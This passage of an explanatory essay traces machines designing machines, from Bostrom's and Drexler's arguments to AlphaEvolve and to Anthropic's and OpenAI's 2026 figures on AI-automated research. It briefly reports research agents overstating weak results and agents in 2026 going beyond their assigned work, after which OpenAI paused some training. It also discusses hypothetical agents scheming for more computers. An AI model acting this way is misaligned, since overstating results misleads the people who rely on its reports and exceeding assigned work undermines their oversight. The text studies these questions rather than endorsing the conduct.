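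The oscillator is good evidence for the first danger but much weaker evidence for the second, because the process that found the radio only tried circuits and kept the ones that scored well, without planning. Bostrom's argument about planning concerned software that did not exist in 2014, and it depends on that software being able to consider actions outside the problem it was set. If it can, the argument does not require a lasting goal, since the software can do harm while pursuing a temporary one.

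### Drexler's research services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether there would be a single designing machine. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how people develop artificial intelligence. Researchers propose designs, write code, collect data, train systems and test the results. Software can take over these tasks one after another. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including the job of developing new services.

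Suppose one service proposes designs for neural nets, a second trains them and a third compares the results. If the best net is good at proposing designs, engineers can use it to replace the first service, and the next round starts with a better proposer. Each improvement helps produce the next, as in Good's argument, but no machine has rewritten itself or had the goal of producing a successor. Drexler accepted that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, and thought that automating research and development was the most direct path to one. Several services would together do the work of Good's ultraintelligent designer, and none of them would need to surpass people at everything.

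People supply the motive in this account by deciding which services to develop and paying for them. Drexler argued that their involvement would not slow the process much. They can choose the directions of research and check the products before anyone uses them, without approving every experiment, just as the head of a laboratory does not have to watch every measurement. How much time this saves depends on how long the checking takes, and people might reasonably want to check a very capable product for months.

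He also argued that a single general agent would have little to offer. If services can do every task people want done, and can develop a new service for any new task, a machine that does everything adds mainly risk. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). In his view, a system that can act for itself will usually outperform one that only advises a person, because it does not have to wait for the person. It can also learn more efficiently by choosing which experiments to run and which data to study. If so, competition will push developers towards agents, whatever they would prefer.

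### Where Bostrom and Drexler disagree

Bostrom and Drexler both thought that machines might design better machines at an accelerating pace, and that an agent with badly chosen goals would be dangerous. Bostrom conceded that many lesser systems might together form a superintelligence, and that software without goals is harmless in most of its present uses. Drexler conceded that some AI services would act as agents within their tasks, that people could use advanced services to build the kind of self-directed agent Bostrom feared, and that people with bad intentions could use the services directly. He therefore claimed only that rapid improvement is possible without such an agent, not that his arrangement of services would be safe.

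Bostrom and Drexler disagreed about how more capable systems would carry out a task. Bostrom expected a powerful enough search to produce agent-like plans even if its users wanted only an answer. Drexler thought strong optimisation could make such plans less likely, because developers who select a service for doing one job quickly and with few resources also select against anything that spends effort on other matters, such as scheming for more computers.

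A service's results depend heavily on the options it searches. Suppose two services each have the temporary goal of finding a faster computer memory by Friday, and neither needs a goal that lasts beyond then. One searches only arrangements of transistors. However powerful it becomes, it can return only another arrangement, and the worst result is something like the accidental radio. The other searches every way of getting the memory, including hiring engineers, renting computers and sending messages, so it could find the kind of plan Bostrom described.

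Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where engineers can divide the work into narrow problems with clear tests, as they often can when laying out a circuit. It is weaker for deciding what kind of machine to design next, because that question is hard to narrow. The designer may need to run experiments, buy equipment and find out what people will pay for. A service allowed to do these things will often produce better designs, so its owners will be tempted to give it more freedom to act.

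## What machines contribute to the design of machines, 2020 to 2026

Chip layout was one of the first design jobs that engineers gave to a modern neural net, and it is the sort of narrow problem that suits Drexler's services. In a 2020 preprint and a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a net that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, most of which are memory. A poor arrangement makes the wires between blocks long, which slows the chip and wastes power. The net places one block at a time. After the last block, a program estimates how long and how crowded the wiring will be, and reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to good layouts more likely. The team reported that in less than six hours the net produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months. Google used the net for its Tensor Processing Units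 (TPUs), the chips it uses to train its own neural nets.

Other researchers disputed how good the net was. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as closely as it could and found that older methods often did better. One of these was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. The Google team replied that the group had not trained the net on other chips first and had given it much less computing power. *Nature* investigated, let the article stand and published an addendum in 2024.

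The two sides disagreed about whether a neural net placed blocks better than other programs. Neither side doubted that a machine could place them, because engineers had used software to do so for decades. But people had already decided what each chip would compute and which blocks it needed.

### Programs that improve by trial

AlphaEvolve, a newer system from Google, works on many more problems. It improves a program by repeated trial (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores any version. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from its database and gives them, with their scores, to Google's language model Gemini, which suggests changes. AlphaEvolve then runs, scores and stores the changed program, and later suggestions build on the versions that did well.

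Ashby's amplifier also combined a source of variations with a test. His variations were random, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of code which changes are worth trying. AlphaEvolve did better as its language model improved. It needs thousands of suggestions for a problem, while a predecessor that used smaller models needed millions.

In one application, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing which machine in a Google data centre should run a new job. A machine can run out of processor time while much of its memory is still free, and the free memory is then useless. The rule calculates *c*, the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m*, the fraction of its free memory. It gives the machine a score of:

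−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. Suppose a job would take a tenth of the free processor capacity and a tenth of the free memory on one machine. That machine's score is −(0.1 + 0.1 + 1 + 1) = −2.2. On another machine, the job would take half the free processor capacity and a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule selects the first machine because the second would be left with plenty of memory but too little processor capacity to use it. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on a simulator of Google's data centres. After Google began using the rule everywhere, it measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources.

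AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that a chip runs very often, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on the chip, and engineers had taken months to write rules for choosing it. In a few days, AlphaEvolve found a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

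The contribution to chip design was smaller. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to remove some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked. According to Novikov and colleagues, the software that engineers use later in the process had independently found the same improvement. Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it had also found better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The update gives no figure for how much better the new chips are as a result.

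All these results are Google's own. They describe a real but weak feedback loop, in which Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that each cycle took months. If every generation of Gemini saved another 1% of training time, 25 generations would save about 22% in total. Cheaper training does not by itself improve a model's design, although developers can spend the savings on a larger model.

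AlphaEvolve handles only problems for which someone can write an automatic test. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but no test that fast can show whether a new idea for a neural net will lead to a more intelligent machine. The same limit made it hard to apply Ashby's amplifier to its own design.

### From assistants to agents

Engineers had to set up each problem for AlphaEvolve carefully. Most researchers first used AI in their own work through a chat assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gives a rough chronology of its own work in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). From 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their files. Coding agents, which can edit files themselves, followed in 2025. By 2026, agents were also running the code they wrote and handing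 hours of work to other agents.

A chat assistant is close to the oracle, since it answers and waits, while an agent is closer to the contractor. The shift from assistants to agents was gradual, as models became able to work for longer without help. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that in March 2024 the best Claude model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a person about four minutes. Two years later the task length was about 12 hours.

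An agent saves time mainly because nobody has to carry each result back to it. In an invented example, fixing a fault takes 60 attempts. With a chat assistant, an engineer spends five minutes on each attempt, copying the suggestion, running it and pasting in the error message, for a total of five hours. With an agent, she spends one hour: ten minutes explaining the fault, twenty answering the agent's questions and thirty checking the result. Even if the agent is no better than the assistant at finding faults, she can deal with five times as many in a day. She can also start several agents at once and leave them running overnight.

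Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the one responsible. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimated that the work would normally take two to three days.

The company's records of code show a similar pattern. The number of lines each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code, and rose more steeply in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. Chat assistants had been available for much of the level period, which suggests that the move to agents made more difference than the introduction of AI help. But the models were also improving throughout, so the records can't separate the effect of agents from that of better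 models. The use of agents has also spread well beyond the laboratories. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### What Anthropic measured

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code is not always better. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

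Such polls call for caution. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report that had used a staff survey, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A researcher who now does day-long jobs in an hour notices the time saved, but may not notice that she would never have bothered with half of those jobs before.

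Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small neural net and measures how much faster the model can make it run while it still passes a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how much waste the original code contains, so this result does not imply that real training would become 52 times as fast. But the comparison with a person is fair because the task is the same, and the model is far ahead on this one part of machine design.

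Anthropic has also tested whether agents can devise experiments. It gave a group of agents an open problem, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and a score for measuring progress. The score ran from the weak model's performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The agents' best technique didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

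Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. Because these were all moments when people had chosen badly, the company also tested 127 moments when people had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Averaging the two sets, which are nearly equal in size, gives the models about two wins in five, but that average would describe ordinary research only if researchers took wrong turns about half the time. The results suggest that a model can offer a useful second opinion even if it doesn't yet choose better than the researcher overall.

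In September 2026 Anthropic tried to sum up AI's role in its AI research and development in one index. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large portions of the task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

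The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it counts work that crosses a threshold, so a slight improvement on many tasks just below that threshold can produce a large rise. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as staff messages and used its own models for the ratings. Outsiders can't check those ratings without seeing the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

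### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its own figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

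This figure measures running time, which can include hours of useless work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The company's data on human help is more informative. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon still saves most of the afternoon, but someone has to notice the mistake.

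OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output of every kind grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and its supporting systems was the largest kind in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs increased noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. That could mean that the agents are bad at planning or that researchers prefer to do it themselves. Planning would be a small share of output in any case, because deciding which of two experiments to run takes few words, while running it takes thousands of lines of code.

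These are the most detailed figures available, but they come from companies that sell the systems and benefit from appearing to be ahead. The companies also have some interest in candour, since both called for more public information about automated research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

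### An independent test of research

Most outside tests of AI agents have used problems whose solutions are scored. On one, METR's RE-Bench, the best agents of 2024 beat human experts when both had two hours. Humans scored higher with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent, according to Tom's Hardware. Those agents are long out of date, and newer ones have beaten expert performance on other scored tasks, such as training a small language model quickly.

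Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate funds for computing, and internet access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

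The agents did all the engineering without human help, understood the questions, and proposed directions close to those the researchers had taken. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, many of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished early, with more than half of the model budget unspent.

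The agents were instructed to submit drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. Minsky had thought that a self-improving program would need to recognise an improvement. Here the AI reviewers could recognise that the work wasn't good enough, but the agents still couldn't work out what would be better.

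The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they released the one on a public topic so that others can judge. The first agents used Claude Opus 4.8. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that one badly designed tool was to blame. However, both models already have successors, and this kind of test provides little evidence about how the next model will perform.

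The result looks inconsistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which agents beat two researchers by a wide margin. The main difference is probably that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve. They could try something, see whether the score went up and continue from there, much as AlphaEvolve does. In the other test, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, as a person designing a new kind of machine usually does, at least at the start.

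Good's account of his machine also left out this judgement. Engineers have supplied it for some problems by writing tests, and on those problems machines can already produce better designs than people, sometimes in days instead of months. On other problems, machines produce plenty of work, but people have to judge its quality.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Engineers now produce several times as much code, but progress has not sped up by the same factor. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model, also found no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues concluded the same month that the feedback loops in AI research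 were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, *k* would still be below 1, so the improvements would die away without continued human effort.

Limits on human review and computing power explain the gap between the work done and the progress made. As agents write more code, people have more code to check, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. The company now has Claude read every change first, and estimated that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. Agents can also propose more experiments, but running them requires more computing power. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in 2026 than before, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

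Machines that can't keep improving machines without people can still speed up those people's work. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it. People who only had to decide what to try, while machines did the rest, could complete many more projects. No machine in that arrangement surpasses people at everything, or even at all of machine design. Good expected people and computers to work closely together before the first ultraintelligent machine, but this partnership is much more productive than any he described. He also inferred a machine's skill at design from its superiority at everything, whereas in practice machines gained some of that skill before they surpassed people at everything.

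Machines' ability to design machines also developed unevenly. A machine that speeds up training code 52-fold can still fail to plan a good study, and skill at one doesn't seem to produce skill at the other. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin with a machine much narrower than Good's, as Chalmers allowed, or the one part of design that the machine can't do might delay it for years.

### Who decides what to work on

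The agents of 2026 can work on a task for hours, choose their own methods and divide the work among other agents, but people still choose the task. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger model and whether to release it. Anthropic found that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still had large gaps. At the top of the scale behind Anthropic's index, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Even that system might only be following a company's standing instruction to improve its models.

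Machines have taken on a growing share of machine design without anyone having to give them a lasting desire for better machines. Companies want the better machines and pay for the work. This fits the reading of Good in which the machine designs when people ask it to. A machine that designs on request won't necessarily keep to the request, and in several cases in 2026 agents went beyond the work people had assigned them.

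After one such case in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. So people can pause work on better machines, at least briefly and in part.

OpenAI's own data provide an example of a partial halt. In August it tightened the security rules for Astra, then its most advanced model, and the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by a further 59% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, and the increased use of those models offset about 85% of the drop.
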